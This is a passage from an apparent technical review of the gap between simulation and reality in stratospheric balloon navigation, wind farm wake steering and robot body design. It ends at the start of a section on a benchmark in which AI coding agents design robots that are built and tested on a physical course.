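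They also compared a planner that used the full forecast, including how the wind changes with place and time, with one that used only the forecast winds directly above and below the balloon, corrected with measurements. The second planner did better, so correcting the forecast's errors helped more than knowing how the wind would vary. Using both kinds of information was only slightly better still. Planning 12 hours ahead worked better than planning 24 hours ahead, perhaps because a longer plan relies on winds that the forecast gets wrong. When the planner waited nearly ten hours before making a new plan, it no longer outperformed Perciatelli44.

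Pasetsky and colleagues also multiplied the noise by different factors. The planner's lead shrank as the noise increased, and at about three times the normal level Perciatelli44 became the better controller. The planner treats its wind estimate as exact, even where the Gaussian process gives it high uncertainty, while Perciatelli44 receives that uncertainty as an input. Perciatelli44 also caps extreme wind speeds before they reach its network, which may keep it from overreacting to them. The better controller for a real balloon therefore depends on the size of real forecast errors, which can be far larger than usual, as the persistent errors near the equator show.

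### Other balloons and other sources of wind

Saunders and colleagues adapted the public simulator to cheap latex balloons, which release helium to sink and drop sand to rise. They went back to ERA5 winds with simplex noise, all from one place in the equatorial Pacific between November 2022 and January 2023. Their policy stayed within 50 km of the target for 25% of three-day simulated flights. They also set minimum times for releasing gas and sand. Without these limits, the policy could have relied on adjustments too small for a real valve to make, even if the simulated winds were realistic.

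A simulator from the US Naval Research Laboratory, also published in 2025, draws its winds from radiosondes, the instruments carried by weather balloons. A radiosonde measures the wind directly at many altitudes, which suits a vehicle that steers by changing altitude. But as Friedrich and colleagues note, weather services launch radiosondes from fixed sites, one to four times a day. The simulator must estimate the wind between launches and between sites, and few sites exist over the tropical oceans, where the reanalyses are least reliable. Agreement between radiosonde winds and a reanalysis would not prove that either is right, because reanalyses include radiosonde data.

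*Reinforcement Learning for Outdoor Balloon Navigation* (2023) also tested a policy on real hardware, at lower altitudes. The policy was trained to reach a chosen point using the locally measured wind and a compressed version of a large-scale weather forecast. Indoors, in an artificial wind, the balloon came within a median of 23 cm of its target over 30 trials in a space 3.5 metres across. Outdoors, it made six fully autonomous flights of about 10 km each and missed its target by an average of 360 metres. At 5 m/s, such a flight takes about 33 minutes, long enough for an uncorrected wind error of 1 m/s to carry the balloon 2 km off target. The policy evidently compensated for much of the error in the forecast, though errors had far less time to build up than on Loon's flights.

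## Wind farms: steering turbine wakes from model to field

Each turbine in a wind farm leaves a wake, a trail of slower and more turbulent air, and any turbine standing in that wake produces less power. Large farms lose 10% to 20% of their yearly energy this way, according to *Collective wind farm operation based on a predictive model increases utility-scale energy production* (Howland, Bas Quesada and colleagues, 2022). Wake steering is meant to recover some of that energy. A controller turns an upstream turbine slightly away from the wind, which reduces that turbine's power somewhat but pushes its wake sideways, away from the turbines behind it. Engineers usually choose the size of the turn, called the yaw angle, by optimizing it in a simulator.

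### A small difference between two uncertain numbers

The Jensen model, a simple formula from 1983, gives the wind speed at a distance x behind a turbine with rotor diameter D:

wake speed / free wind speed = 1 − (1 − √(1 − C)) / (1 + 2kx/D)²

C is the thrust coefficient, which describes how strongly the rotor holds back the wind, and k describes how quickly the wake spreads and mixes with the surrounding air. If C is 0.8 and k is 0.05, the wind reaching a second turbine five rotor diameters downstream has 75% of its free speed. Power grows with the cube of wind speed, so that turbine produces only 43% of what it would in free wind. If k is 0.075 instead, it produces 55%.

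Modelers often estimate the upstream turbine's power by multiplying it by the cosine of the yaw angle raised to an exponent. The exponent is 3 if only the wind component perpendicular to the rotor matters, but fits to particular turbines have given lower values, such as 1.88. A 20-degree turn reduces the turbine's power by 17% with an exponent of 3 and by 11% with 1.88. Howland and colleagues warn that any such formula can be badly wrong, because the real loss also depends on how the wind changes with height.

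Suppose the turn restores a third of the power that the downstream turbine was losing. In percent of one turbine's power in free wind, the results are:

| k | Cosine exponent | Upstream loss | Downstream gain | Change in the pair's total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.88 | 11 | 19 | +5.6% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 17 | 19 | +1.4% |
| 0.075 | 1.88 | 11 | 15 | +2.5% |
| 0.075 | 3 | 17 | 15 | −1.3% |

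An engineer who assumes the values in the top row expects a gain of 5.6%, but the pair loses power if the bottom row is correct. Either error alone would have left some gain. The selection effect also tends to make the prediction too optimistic.

The restored third is itself a guess, because it depends on how far the wake moves. Doekemeijer, Fleming and van Wingerden (2018), in *A tutorial on the synthesis and validation of a closed-loop wind farm controller*, give the initial angle of the deflected wake as

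θ ≈ (0.3γ / cos γ) × (1 − √(1 − C cos γ))

where γ is the yaw angle in radians. For a 20-degree turn and C = 0.8, θ is only 3.2 degrees. Even if the wake continued in a straight line, it would move just 0.28 diameters sideways over five diameters. A 4-degree change in wind direction moves it by 0.35 diameters. The controller therefore needs to know the wind direction to within a few degrees, or it may push the wake onto the turbine it was meant to protect.

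Howland and colleagues measured how much the direction in which a turbine is turned matters at a wind farm in India. They held the front turbine in a row of three at fixed yaw angles for an hour at a time, including many angles they expected to perform poorly. With the wind about 5 degrees off the line of the row, turning the front turbine 20 degrees one way raised the total power of the three by 28.6%, while turning it 20 degrees the other way lowered it by 5.1%.

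### From fast formulas to large-eddy simulation

FLORIS, a widely used open-source program, combines formulas for the depth, width and deflection of each wake. It is a steady model, meaning it computes average conditions and assumes every wake has settled. In *Field experiment for open-loop yaw-based wake steering*, Doekemeijer, Kern and colleagues (2021) report that it takes between 10 milliseconds and a second to run. They used it to find the best yaw angles for about 2,000 combinations of wind direction, speed and turbulence, which took 102 hours of processor time.

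FAST.Farm is a slower, dynamic model in which wakes meander, merge and take time to travel downstream. *WFCRL* (Bizon Monroc, Bušić and colleagues, 2025) reports that FAST.Farm's power predictions are within 2% to 7% of real measurements on average, though errors can reach 18% for downstream turbines in light wind. Large-eddy simulation needs far more computation. Engineers use it to test controllers before a field trial and to tune the constants in faster models, since it gives the complete flow without measurement error. In the 2018 tutorial, a controller that kept recalibrating FLORIS while running raised the power of nine turbines by up to 11% in a large-eddy simulation.

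The fast formulas can have large errors on a real farm. Siguenza-Alvarado, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing engineering wake models against operational data*, compared four sets of these formulas with ten-minute measurements from Lillgrund, a tightly packed farm of 48 turbines off southern Sweden. Errors in the predicted power of the whole farm ranged from −13% to +30%. The average error for individual turbines was between 3% and 23% and grew deeper into the farm, as errors in each wake calculation carried into the next. Some totals were accurate only because errors at different turbines canceled out.

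These errors are much larger than the gains that wake steering offers, but a controller can work with a wrong total as long as the model ranks the yaw angles correctly. In the Indian experiment, the model's top-ranked angle was within 5 degrees of the best measured angle for five of six wind directions.

### Moving learned policies to a better simulator

Training a policy in FAST.Farm from scratch is very slow, so researchers often train in FLORIS and treat FAST.Farm as a stand-in for the real farm. Bizon Monroc and colleagues did this with a row of three turbines. In FAST.Farm, the policy trained in FLORIS produced 15% more power than turbines that simply face the wind, compared with 21% more for the best known policy for that row. When the policy continued learning in FAST.Farm for a simulated day, its gain fell to zero on average.

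A delay that FLORIS leaves out may explain the fall. In FLORIS, a turn immediately affects every turbine downstream, but in FAST.Farm the effect takes at least a minute to reach the next turbine, about 500 metres away, in an 8 m/s wind. The policy makes a decision every three seconds, so for about 20 decisions after a turn, the turn's only effect on power is the upstream turbine's loss. By the time the next turbine benefits, turbulence has changed the power too.

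Other policies have transferred better. In *Noise Steering*, de Frutos, Corban and colleagues (2026) trained one to maximize the power of six turbines while keeping noise in a nearby area below 40 decibels. A turbine is quietest in the plane of its rotor, so turning it redirects its noise as well as its wake. Before training, the researchers recalibrated FLORIS using 16 FAST.Farm simulations, which cut the average difference between the two models' predictions of turbine power from 15% to 7%. In FAST.Farm with steady wind, the unchanged policy broke the noise limit only at the highest wind speed tested. At other speeds it was too cautious, with noise up to 2.5 decibels lower than FLORIS had predicted.

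In turbulent wind, the policy stayed below the limit 92% of the time and produced 7.4% less power than turbines that ignored noise. The standard method of slowing all the turbines equally lost 18.1%. But at 10 m/s, steering reduced power in turbulent wind, although it had slightly increased power in steady wind. Turbulence mixes a wake with the surrounding air sooner, as a higher k does in the worked example, so there was less power to recover. The wind direction was constant in all of these tests.

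A wind farm can also lose power while a policy learns on site. Nilsen, Quick and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control via Expert Demonstrations*, estimated this loss in a dynamic simulation of four turbines. An untrained policy initially produced about 12% less power than turbines facing the wind. Training it first to imitate yaw angles from a steady model brought its initial output roughly level with those turbines, but short of the 5.96% gain from applying the model's angles directly with a lookup table.

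After 500,000 further decisions, the learned policies gained just over 6%, with or without the demonstrations. At one decision every ten seconds, that is 58 days of continuous operation. The simulator could generate new wind conditions at any time, but a real farm would have to wait for each wind direction to occur.

### When the wind direction wanders

A policy trained in only one wind direction can learn good yaw angles without learning how they depend on direction. When a row of turbines is exactly in line with the wind, turning them left or right works equally well. Bizon Monroc and colleagues found that their policies settled on about +30 degrees in some cases and −30 in others. If the wind shifts a few degrees to one side of the row, only one of those choices still moves the wake away from the next turbine.

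The researchers compared policies trained in one fixed wind with policies trained in a new wind speed and direction for each run. These are the scores in FLORIS, which combine power with a penalty for mechanical loads:

| Farm | Wind in training | Score in the fixed wind | Score in varied winds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three turbines in a row | Fixed | 239.5 | 354.8 |
| Three turbines in a row | Varied | 203.7 | 406.0 |
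| Seven turbines, copied from a French farm | Fixed | 351.0 | 329.9 |
| Seven turbines, copied from a French farm | Varied | 321.8 | 354.6 |

In varied winds, the policies trained in a fixed wind scored 13% lower on the row and 7% lower on the French layout. The policies trained in varied winds, however, did worse in the fixed wind. The comparison probably understates the difficulty of real wind, because the wind direction stayed constant within each run.

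Real turbines also turn slowly. At 0.3 degrees per second, the limit that de Frutos and colleagues used, a turbine needs more than two minutes to go from −20 to +20 degrees. If the wind keeps crossing the line of the row, the turbine may spend much of its time at angles that benefit no turbine, and frequent turning wears out the machinery. One remedy is hysteresis, in which the turbine keeps its current angle until the wind has moved clearly to the other side.

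Because wind direction varies, engineers often choose yaw angles that work well on average over a range of directions. This protects against random errors, but not against a sensor that always reads a few degrees too high. In *Yaw-based wake steering control under field uncertainties*, Muller, Gremmo and colleagues (2026) tested a constant error of this kind in a large-eddy simulation of a row of four offshore turbines. The row stood 2 degrees off the wind, and the right command for the front turbine was about −20 degrees. With a 4-degree error, the wind seemed to come from the other side of the row, so the command became +19 degrees. The expected power gain turned into a slight loss, even though the researchers had optimized the angles for random direction errors with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. A 2-degree error in the turbines' own position made little difference.

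Wake steering requires the compass direction of the wind to determine which turbines stand in which wakes. A sensor error in compass direction is therefore serious for wake steering, although it is harmless for a turbine operating alone, which only has to face the wind.

### Field trials

The Italian trial shows several model errors. Doekemeijer and colleagues applied yaw angles from FLORIS to two turbines on a farm in Sardinia from August 2019 to February 2020, switching the steering on and off every 35 minutes. Their calculation covered three turbines at a time and ignored the rest, so a steered wake could hit a turbine that had been left out. For the three turbines, FLORIS predicted a fairly steady gain of about 3%. The measured gain was 16% at one wind direction and 26% at another, though the second figure is very uncertain. The turbines lost power at wind directions near 250 degrees.

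In FLORIS, turning a turbine left or right reduces its power by the same amount. On the real front turbine, turning one way reduced power by about 10%, while turning the other way slightly increased it. Doekemeijer and colleagues suspect a badly calibrated wind vane. If the turbine was not facing the wind to begin with, some of the measured gain came from correcting its aim, not from steering wakes. FLORIS also left out the hilly terrain and made the wakes recover too quickly, so it underestimated the benefit of steering, and the angles calculated with it were probably too small.

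Earlier trials reviewed by Doekemeijer and colleagues had similarly mixed results. A 2012 test on a scaled-down farm was inconclusive. For two turbines spaced three rotor diameters apart, output rose by up to 7% in some wind directions and fell by as much in others. A farm of six turbines increased its output by up to 47% in certain light winds, but gained almost nothing over a year.

The Indian farm shows why large gains can shrink so much. After the experiment with fixed angles, Howland and colleagues ran a second one from December 2020 to March 2021, in which the yaw angles followed the wind. They alternated between steering and normal operation every two and a half hours. The changes in energy, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

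| Wind speed | Directions that cause wake losses | All directions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 m/s | +2.7% ± 0.8 | +1.0% ± 0.6 |
| All speeds | +1.0% ± 0.5 | +0.3% ± 0.3 |

Steering helps only when one turbine stands in another's wake and the wind is too weak for both to run at full power. Stronger winds contribute more of the energy and leave less to gain from steering. Between 8 and 10 m/s, the middle turbine produced less energy with steering than without it. It was turned away from the wind while standing in a wake itself.

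Simley (2021) reports a three-month trial in France with two turbines 3.7 rotor diameters apart. Steering reduced wake losses by 5.6% in the wind directions studied, or by 9.3% after a correction for the site's long-term winds. These are percentages of the power lost to wakes, not of total output. If a wake reduces two turbines' combined power by 20%, cutting that loss by 5.6% raises their output by about 1.4%.

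*Validating wake steering with open data* (Clerc, Torner and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest trial, which ran from January to April 2026 at Hill of Towie in Scotland. The trial combined wake steering with collective yaw control, in which turbines share wind measurements so that each one follows the wind more accurately. RES sells the controller and also carried out the analysis. Steering raised the output of the turbine pairs by 1.3% (± 0.5 percentage points) in the wind directions where it was possible. Those directions supply only about 18% of the long-term energy, so steering adds roughly 0.2% to the yearly total.

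Collective yaw control accounts for most of the overall gain of 0.7%, which has an uncertainty of 0.4 percentage points and an estimated 95% chance of being above zero. The site is not ideal for steering because its wind is fairly turbulent and its wake losses are modest, at an estimated 7.6%. Steering made the upstream turbines turn 35% more in the wind directions where it was active.

### Learning from logged data

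A wind farm continuously records its power, wind and yaw angles, so offline reinforcement learning could in principle train a policy from these records without a simulator. An algorithm trains a network on a fixed set of logged situations, actions and rewards to estimate the return that follows each action. A policy then learns to choose the actions with the highest estimates. The selection effect is again the danger, because the network may greatly overrate actions that never occur in the data.

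Su, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control*, limit this danger by training the policy to maximize

λ × estimated return − (policy's action − logged action)² − smoothness penalty

The middle term keeps the policy close to actions in the data, and λ controls how far the policy can move from them to get a higher estimated return. The smoothness penalty discourages large changes in yaw angle when the measurements change only slightly.

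A wind tunnel experiment in Milan tested the method on three model turbines with rotors 1.1 metres across, spaced five diameters apart. A turntable under the turbines reproduced five days of wind directions recorded in northern Germany, compressed into 90 minutes. The direction varied by up to 15 degrees to either side of the row. The policy learned with the offline method produced about 10% more power than turbines that always faced the wind. A lookup table from a model calibrated with measured data did equally well, as did a policy trained by conventional reinforcement learning in a simulator, but the offline method needed only about 5% of the conventional method's training time.

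This is good physical evidence that a learned policy can follow a changing wind direction, but conditions in the tunnel were easier than on a wind farm. Wind speed and turbulence stayed constant, and the controller read the wind direction from the turntable, so the experiment did not include the constant sensor error that reversed the yaw commands in Muller and colleagues' simulation. The initial training data also came from the same nine stretches of recorded wind as the test. A 10% gain in winds chosen to blow nearly along the row could still mean a gain of less than 1% over a year at a real site.

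The learned policy may have practical advantages over a lookup table even when it produces no more power. A lookup table stores yaw angles for separate wind directions and interpolates between them. Where the best angle switches from, say, +20 to −20 degrees, interpolation can give a command near zero, which barely steers the wake. Engineers would also need a new table whenever a turbine is out of service. Su and colleagues suggest retraining the policy on data from the changed farm instead, but have not yet tested this.

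Offline learning needs records in which the yaw angles vary. On a normal farm every turbine faces the wind, so years of records may contain almost nothing about the effect of turning a turbine 20 degrees away from it. Su and colleagues had data from turbines that faced the wind and from turbines steered by many lookup tables, which were built with three wake models of differing quality. Much of the variation their policy learned from came from these model-based controllers, although the policy itself uses no wake model.

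Ordinary records are more useful for calibrating a physical model. Howland and colleagues adjusted the wake-spreading rate until their model matched the power of the downstream turbines in normal operation, then used the model to predict what would happen when they turned the front turbine. In the worked example, an engineer could use such data to determine whether k is 0.05 or 0.075, because the downstream turbine's power differs between the two cases. The engineer could not determine the cosine exponent from the same data, because no turbine had turned away from the wind. Howland and colleagues used the forces on the blades to calculate how much power a turbine loses when it turns, and Doekemeijer and colleagues recommend measuring this loss in a separate experiment.

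Trials that switch steering on and off provide both kinds of information. A 2026 project listed in WindEurope's *Presentations* (2026) uses about a year of data from such a trial to choose and tune a FLORIS model, because different wake models, and different settings of the same model, can predict very different gains. Collecting enough data can be slow. At Hill of Towie, only three of the six turbine pairs in the steering test recorded more than 100 hours in each mode over the four months. Clerc and colleagues published the trial data together with ten years of the farm's operating records, so other researchers can try offline learning with data from a full-size farm.

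## Robot bodies optimized in simulation and then manufactured

When an optimizer searches over the shapes of machines, its simulator cannot be checked against records from those machines, because they do not exist yet. *RoboBuilder* states that the simulator "must hold for designs nobody has built yet". Wind farm engineers, by contrast, can check a model against years of records from the turbines it describes.

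A simulator fitted to careful measurements of one robot can still be wrong about the next. Suppose the friction under a robot's foot is 0.3 times the load, plus 0.4 newtons for each square centimetre of contact, but the simulator models only the part proportional to load. On the existing robot, a foot with 5 cm² of contact carries 10 newtons, and the engineer measures 5 newtons of friction. Setting the simulated coefficient to 0.5 reproduces this measurement. The optimizer then proposes a pointed foot with 1 cm² of contact and a flat one with 15 cm². Under the same load, the simulator still gives 5 newtons for both, but the real values are 3.4 and 9. Errors that depend on shape change how the designs rank, and the search tends to select the overrated ones.

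The score of a body also depends on the policy that controls it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents*, a survey of more than one hundred studies, write the task as one optimization inside another:

best body = the body ω that maximizes R(best policy for ω, ω)

where R is a measure of performance. Even a minor change of shape can make a learned policy useless, so each candidate typically needs its own training. A low score may therefore mean a poor body or just a poorly trained policy.

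A manufactured robot never quite matches its optimized design. *Towards Shared Embodied Intelligence in Humanoid Robots through Optimization Development and Testing* (2026), which describes the humanoid ergoCub, lists three reasons. The optimization used simplified shapes, it assumed simplified mass distributions such as uniform density, and the real robot had to accommodate wiring, covers, reused components and mechanical tolerances.

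### How much noise a simulator should contain

Early work on this problem used evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidates, make altered copies of the better ones and discard the worse ones. In *Noise and the reality gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) used one to find controllers for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. They kept the robot's body design fixed, fitted the simulator to measurements of the robot, and studied how much random noise to add to the simulated sensors and motors.

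They evolved small neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving to a lamp. The noise was zero, equal to the measured level, or twice the measured level, with five evolutionary runs for each combination. They then ran the 30 resulting controllers on the real robot and scored how closely its behavior matched the simulation, out of 10:

| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Driving to the lamp |
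|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as measured | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The researchers gave these scores by eye, but individual failures show why both extremes did worse. In a simulation without noise, one controller learned to turn exactly 90 degrees each time, so it circled the arena forever. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off this route and hit obstacles because its network was blind on one side.

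Adding noise to a simulator does not always make a controller more reliable on a real robot. Another controller, developed with too much simulated noise, came to depend on it. When the robot faced the lamp, both its light readings were just below the level needed for the network to drive it forward. In the simulator, noise regularly pushed both readings over that level. The real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed away from it.

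Jakobi and colleagues warned that their approach would quickly become less feasible as a robot's interactions with its surroundings became more complex. The Khepera robot was unusually easy to simulate because it had accurate motors and ran on a flat floor.

### Evolved machines from a 3D printer

Five years later, in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) evolved the body as well. Their building blocks were bars, motors that change a bar's length, and artificial neurons. The search started from 200 empty designs and ran for 300 to 600 generations, rewarding the distance a machine moved over 12 cycles of its neural network. A 3D printer then made three of the winning designs, including their joints, and a person only had to snap in the motors.

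The table gives the distances, with the real ones adjusted because the printed machines were smaller than the simulated ones:

| Machine | Simulated | Real | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm | 0% |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm | 62% |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm | 73% |

The machine with the lowest simulated score went farthest in reality. Lipson and Pollack attribute the losses to limbs slipping on the floor, which the simulated friction did not reproduce. The machines had no sensors, so their controllers could not respond to a slip.

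All three machines moved by the same mechanism as in simulation, and on that basis Lipson and Pollack write that the machines faithfully reproduced the simulated behavior. That is a fair description of how the machines moved, but it would also apply to a machine that performed only a quarter as well as it had in simulation.

### Learning where the simulator can be trusted

One response is to keep the imperfect simulator and learn which of its predictions to trust. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) explains this method, called the transferability approach, which the three researchers had introduced in 2012. They tested it on a four-legged robot made from a kit. Two numbers determined the robot's gait, and the score was the distance it covered in ten seconds.

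The best gaits optimized only in simulation covered 1,294 mm there but an average of 411 mm on the robot. The distances on the robot had a standard deviation of 425 mm, so some gaits transferred well and others hardly moved the robot.

Because there were only two numbers to vary, the researchers could map the real and simulated scores across the full range, with 5,500 trials of each. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have a single important peak. But the maps overlapped in places, and many gaits covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the robot. A search that stayed in the overlap would find a good gait without any improvement to the simulator.

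The method looks for this overlap as follows:

1. Run an evolutionary search in simulation with a population of 40 gaits.
2. Every 20 generations, take the gait that differs most from the others, run it on the real robot, and measure how far the real path departs from the simulated one.
3. From these few tests, estimate the mismatch for every other gait, using three features of its simulated behavior: the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading.
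4. Continue the search with two goals, a long simulated distance and a small estimated mismatch.
5. At the end, choose the gait with the longest distance among those whose estimated transferability is above a set threshold.

With about ten real trials, the method found gaits that performed almost equally well in simulation and on the robot. These gaits moved the real robot farther than those from any of the alternatives, including optimization directly on the robot with 20 trials. The best possible gaits went farther still, covering about 1,500 mm.

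Mouret and colleagues argue that the mismatch between simulation and reality is easier to learn than performance. A model has to reproduce much of a robot's mechanics to predict how far it will walk, but it may only need to detect that the simulated robot leaps unrealistically off the ground to predict that a gait will not transfer.

The experiment again used a single body. If the search had also varied the shape, each real trial would have needed a new robot. Lipson and Pollack's machines took 12 to 22 hours to print, so at that rate ten trials would have required about a week of printing.

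### Sixteen flapping wings

In *Sim2real gap is non-monotonic with robot complexity*, Rosser, Kok and colleagues (2019) were able to measure how the gap changes with shape because their wings were cheap and quick to build. Each wing was made from carbon rods, steel wire and plastic film, weighed about a gram, cost a dollar and took two hours to assemble.

The researchers' simulator treated a wing as a row of flat blades joined by elastic hinges and computed the force on each blade with a simple aerodynamic formula. An evolutionary algorithm searched for wings with high lift that needed little power and torque. The researchers built 13 of the evolved wings and three designed by hand, flapped each one five times a second on a test stand, and measured the lift.

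They defined the complexity of a wing as

complexity = ½ × (number of blades / largest number of blades + span / largest span)

and the gap as

gap = (real lift − simulated lift) / highest simulated lift of any wing

so a negative gap means that the real wing produced less lift than predicted. They expected the gap to worsen steadily with complexity, because every added blade brings its own errors. Instead, most wings with a complexity up to about 0.6 matched or exceeded their predicted lift, and beyond that the real lift collapsed. These are five of the evolved wings, with lift in grams:

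| Wing | Blades | Span | Complexity | Simulated lift | Real lift | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 | 308 mm | 0.54 | 2.9 | 10.1 | +0.52 |
| G | 3 | 393 mm | 0.62 | 8.0 | 7.2 | −0.06 |
| H | 3 | 479 mm | 0.71 | 12.3 | 2.3 | −0.72 |
| I | 4 | 443 mm | 0.75 | 5.4 | 2.4 | −0.22 |
| M | 5 | 526 mm | 0.92 | 13.9 | 4.4 | −0.68 |

The seven simpler evolved wings averaged 5.0 grams of lift in simulation and 6.9 in reality, while the six more complex ones averaged 11.3 in simulation and 3.1 in reality. Wing C, which performed best in reality, had the lowest simulated lift of all 13.

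Rosser and colleagues think the simpler wings, below the threshold, did better than predicted because of wake capture, the extra force a wing gets when it meets air that its previous stroke disturbed. The simulator did not model this effect. They attribute the collapse of the complex wings, above the threshold, to small errors in the blades that compound one another.

The second explanation is less certain, because the complexity measure combines the number of blades with the span. Wings C, G and H all have three blades, but the gap falls from +0.52 to −0.72 as the span increases. A longer wing moves faster at the tip and probably bends more, so errors in the simulated airflow and elasticity may matter more, regardless of the number of blades. The search may also have contributed, since it favored high simulated lift and most of the complex wings had very high predicted lift.

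The search was still useful, because three evolved wings produced more real lift than the best hand-designed wing's 6.4 grams. All the wings flapped in the same fixed pattern, so these results don't show whether a policy adapted to each wing could have recovered some of the lost lift.

### Soft robots that moved the wrong way

Kriegman, Mohammadi Nasab and colleagues (2019) built 108 robot bodies for *Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs*, far more than anyone before them. Of the 24 earlier transfer studies they list, 15 used a single body and only two used ten or more.

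Each robot fits in a block two cubes wide, two deep and two high. Each of the eight positions is empty, holds a passive silicone cube, or holds an active one that swells when air is pumped in. This gives 3⁸ = 6,561 configurations. The researchers simulated all of them rather than using a search algorithm, which could have missed the best, and scored each by the distance it moved in any direction. They then manufactured the 100 highest-scoring configurations, many of which are rotated copies of one another.

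The researchers tested the movement of only nine of the 108 robots, three times each. The other 99 were what they call sketches, physical models that show whether a shape can be made and stands up.

The nine robots transferred well by the chosen score, and the two that moved farthest in simulation also moved farthest in reality. Each of these two is a flat plate of four cubes with a fifth attached as a limb. However, the real versions of both moved in the opposite direction from the simulated ones. In simulation, one of them pushed itself away from its swelling limb, while the real one used the limb to pull itself forward. The score did not account for direction, so this difference did not affect it.

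Kriegman and colleagues suspected friction and tried many combinations of the simulated friction coefficients, but none made all nine robots move in the right direction. They then divided each simulated cube into 27 smaller ones to model contact with the floor more finely, and still found no combination that worked.

If only a parameter were wrong, some setting would have fixed the error, so the friction model itself is probably wrong. It makes friction proportional to load, but the friction of soft silicone also depends on the area of contact, as in the example of the feet. Earlier research on another soft robot found that the area-dependent part of friction can determine which way the robot crawls. An engineer with only one of the nine robots might have found friction coefficients that reproduced its movement and concluded that the simulator was calibrated.

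### What engineers have built since

Some later projects fed measurements back into the design process. *Exploring the Effects of Robotic Design on Learning and Neural Control* (Powers, 2021) describes a soft robot that changes shape to suit the ground. While building prototypes, the researchers measured the actuators' limits and added those limits to the simulator. The finished robot rolls on flat ground and flattens to crawl up slopes as steep as about 14 degrees.

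Most projects have built only a few designs. Researchers built four for *Text2Robot* (2024), which evolves walking robots from written descriptions. The robots replayed joint positions recorded in simulation, and the paper describes their walking as a successful but "primitive" transfer. *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (2024) reports on one manufactured design. When the researchers removed one of its active springs, the robot could no longer move forward, so its movement depended on the evolved design and was not just the result of shaking.

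*Computational Design and Fabrication of Modular Robots with Untethered Control* (2025) presents three frog-like robots optimized for walking, climbing and swimming. The researchers tuned the gaits by hand on the real robots, so the final performance is weak evidence of the simulator's accuracy. *Bridging Language and Physics* (2026) reports that three flexible robots designed with a language model performed real tasks, though a significant sim-to-real gap remains.

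Other researchers have not built their optimized bodies. The designs in *Generating Freeform Endoskeletal Robots* (2024) exist only in simulation, although the paper argues that evolving many different bodies raises the chance that at least one will transfer to reality. *Shape Your Body* (2026) tests its policy on three unmodified commercial robots but does not test its new designs on hardware.

*Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots* (Boekel, Ding and Della Santina, November 2026) describes a four-legged robot called Dogger with replaceable printed legs. The optimizer adjusts five numbers: the lengths of three leg segments, the size of a wheel that sets the stiffness of a spring in the knee, and the point at which the spring engages. The trunk, motors and electronics stay the same, so measurements of them remain valid for every design.

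A single policy controls all the designs. It receives the five numbers as inputs and trains on thousands of simulated bodies at once, so it does not need retraining for each candidate. The search minimizes the energy used per metre, including the electricity for the onboard computer. On hardware, the chosen designs used 18.6% less energy per metre on an inspection task and 35.7% less when carrying a load, compared with standard legs whose springs were disengaged. Both configurations were physical, so these percentages measure the benefit of the design rather than the sim-to-real gap.

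Boekel and colleagues randomized the robot's physics while training the policy but not while choosing the design, and they gave every candidate the same sequence of noise. This makes the comparison between designs fair, but it also means a design could be chosen partly because it suits that version of the simulator.

Better simulators would help, but *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement* (2025), a paper on designing humanoid bodies and controllers together, argues that greater fidelity alone cannot guarantee that a simulator responds correctly to changes in shape. It recommends testing components of the shortlisted designs on real hardware before using them.

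Outside robotics, engineers have built and tested structures that unfold, materials with designed microstructures, air-driven actuators and garments. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a review of simulators that supply gradients, cites these as evidence that automated design can take fabrication into account. It adds that creating designs that work despite manufacturing tolerances remains a practical challenge.

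Researchers still do not routinely report transfer rates in such work. Several of these teams built between one and four designs and described the outcome mainly in words or video. If a team builds three designs and all of them work, the true success rate for similar designs could still be as low as about 30%. Rosser and colleagues' table of predicted and measured lift for every wing is unusually informative, partly because they also built wings with modest predicted lift. If they had built only the six wings with the highest simulated lift, the best real wing would have produced 7.2 grams of lift instead of 10.1.

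## Machines designed by AI agents and tested on a physical course

For *RoboBuilder*, a benchmark from November 2026, Nehme and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built every robot design that passed a crossing task in simulation, to measure how often such designs fail in reality. AI coding agents (language models that write and run programs) produced the designs, and one of them also corrected the simulator. The researchers assembled 135 robots by hand, including early prototypes and repaired versions, in an estimated 240 hours.

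### The task

Each agent receives a description of an obstacle and a stock of about 3,000 standard parts of 132 types, including bricks, beams, gears, wheels, chains and motors. It has to submit a list of parts that specifies how they are placed and connected to form a complete robot, and a program of timed commands that set each motor to one of a few speeds. The robots have no sensors, so the program runs the same way whatever happens on the course.

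The obstacles are a ramp, a wall, steps, a gap, a gap with a drop, a narrow bridge, a rope, round bumps, a seesaw and a U-turn on a tilted plate. Each comes at three levels, with the obstacle getting harder and the time limit tighter. An agent can run 30 simulations per task. If none of its designs passes, it gets 30 more and may add one custom part. It writes the part as code for a 3D printer and can use up to four copies.

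A robot passes if it reaches the goal in time and stays upright there for five seconds in each of three simulated runs. One run uses the planned start, one shifts it by 1 millimetre and one delays it by 50 milliseconds.

The four agents ran on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. With the printed part included, they passed 39 of 40 tasks at level 1, 28 at level 2 and 19 at level 3. A random search and an evolutionary algorithm with the same parts and number of simulations passed no tasks. The median passing robot has 114 pieces and takes about 80 minutes to assemble, so the agents did nearly all their testing in simulation.

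### Counting the passes that fail

*RoboBuilder* defines the sim-to-real gap as a probability:

gap = P(the robot fails on the real course | it passes in simulation)

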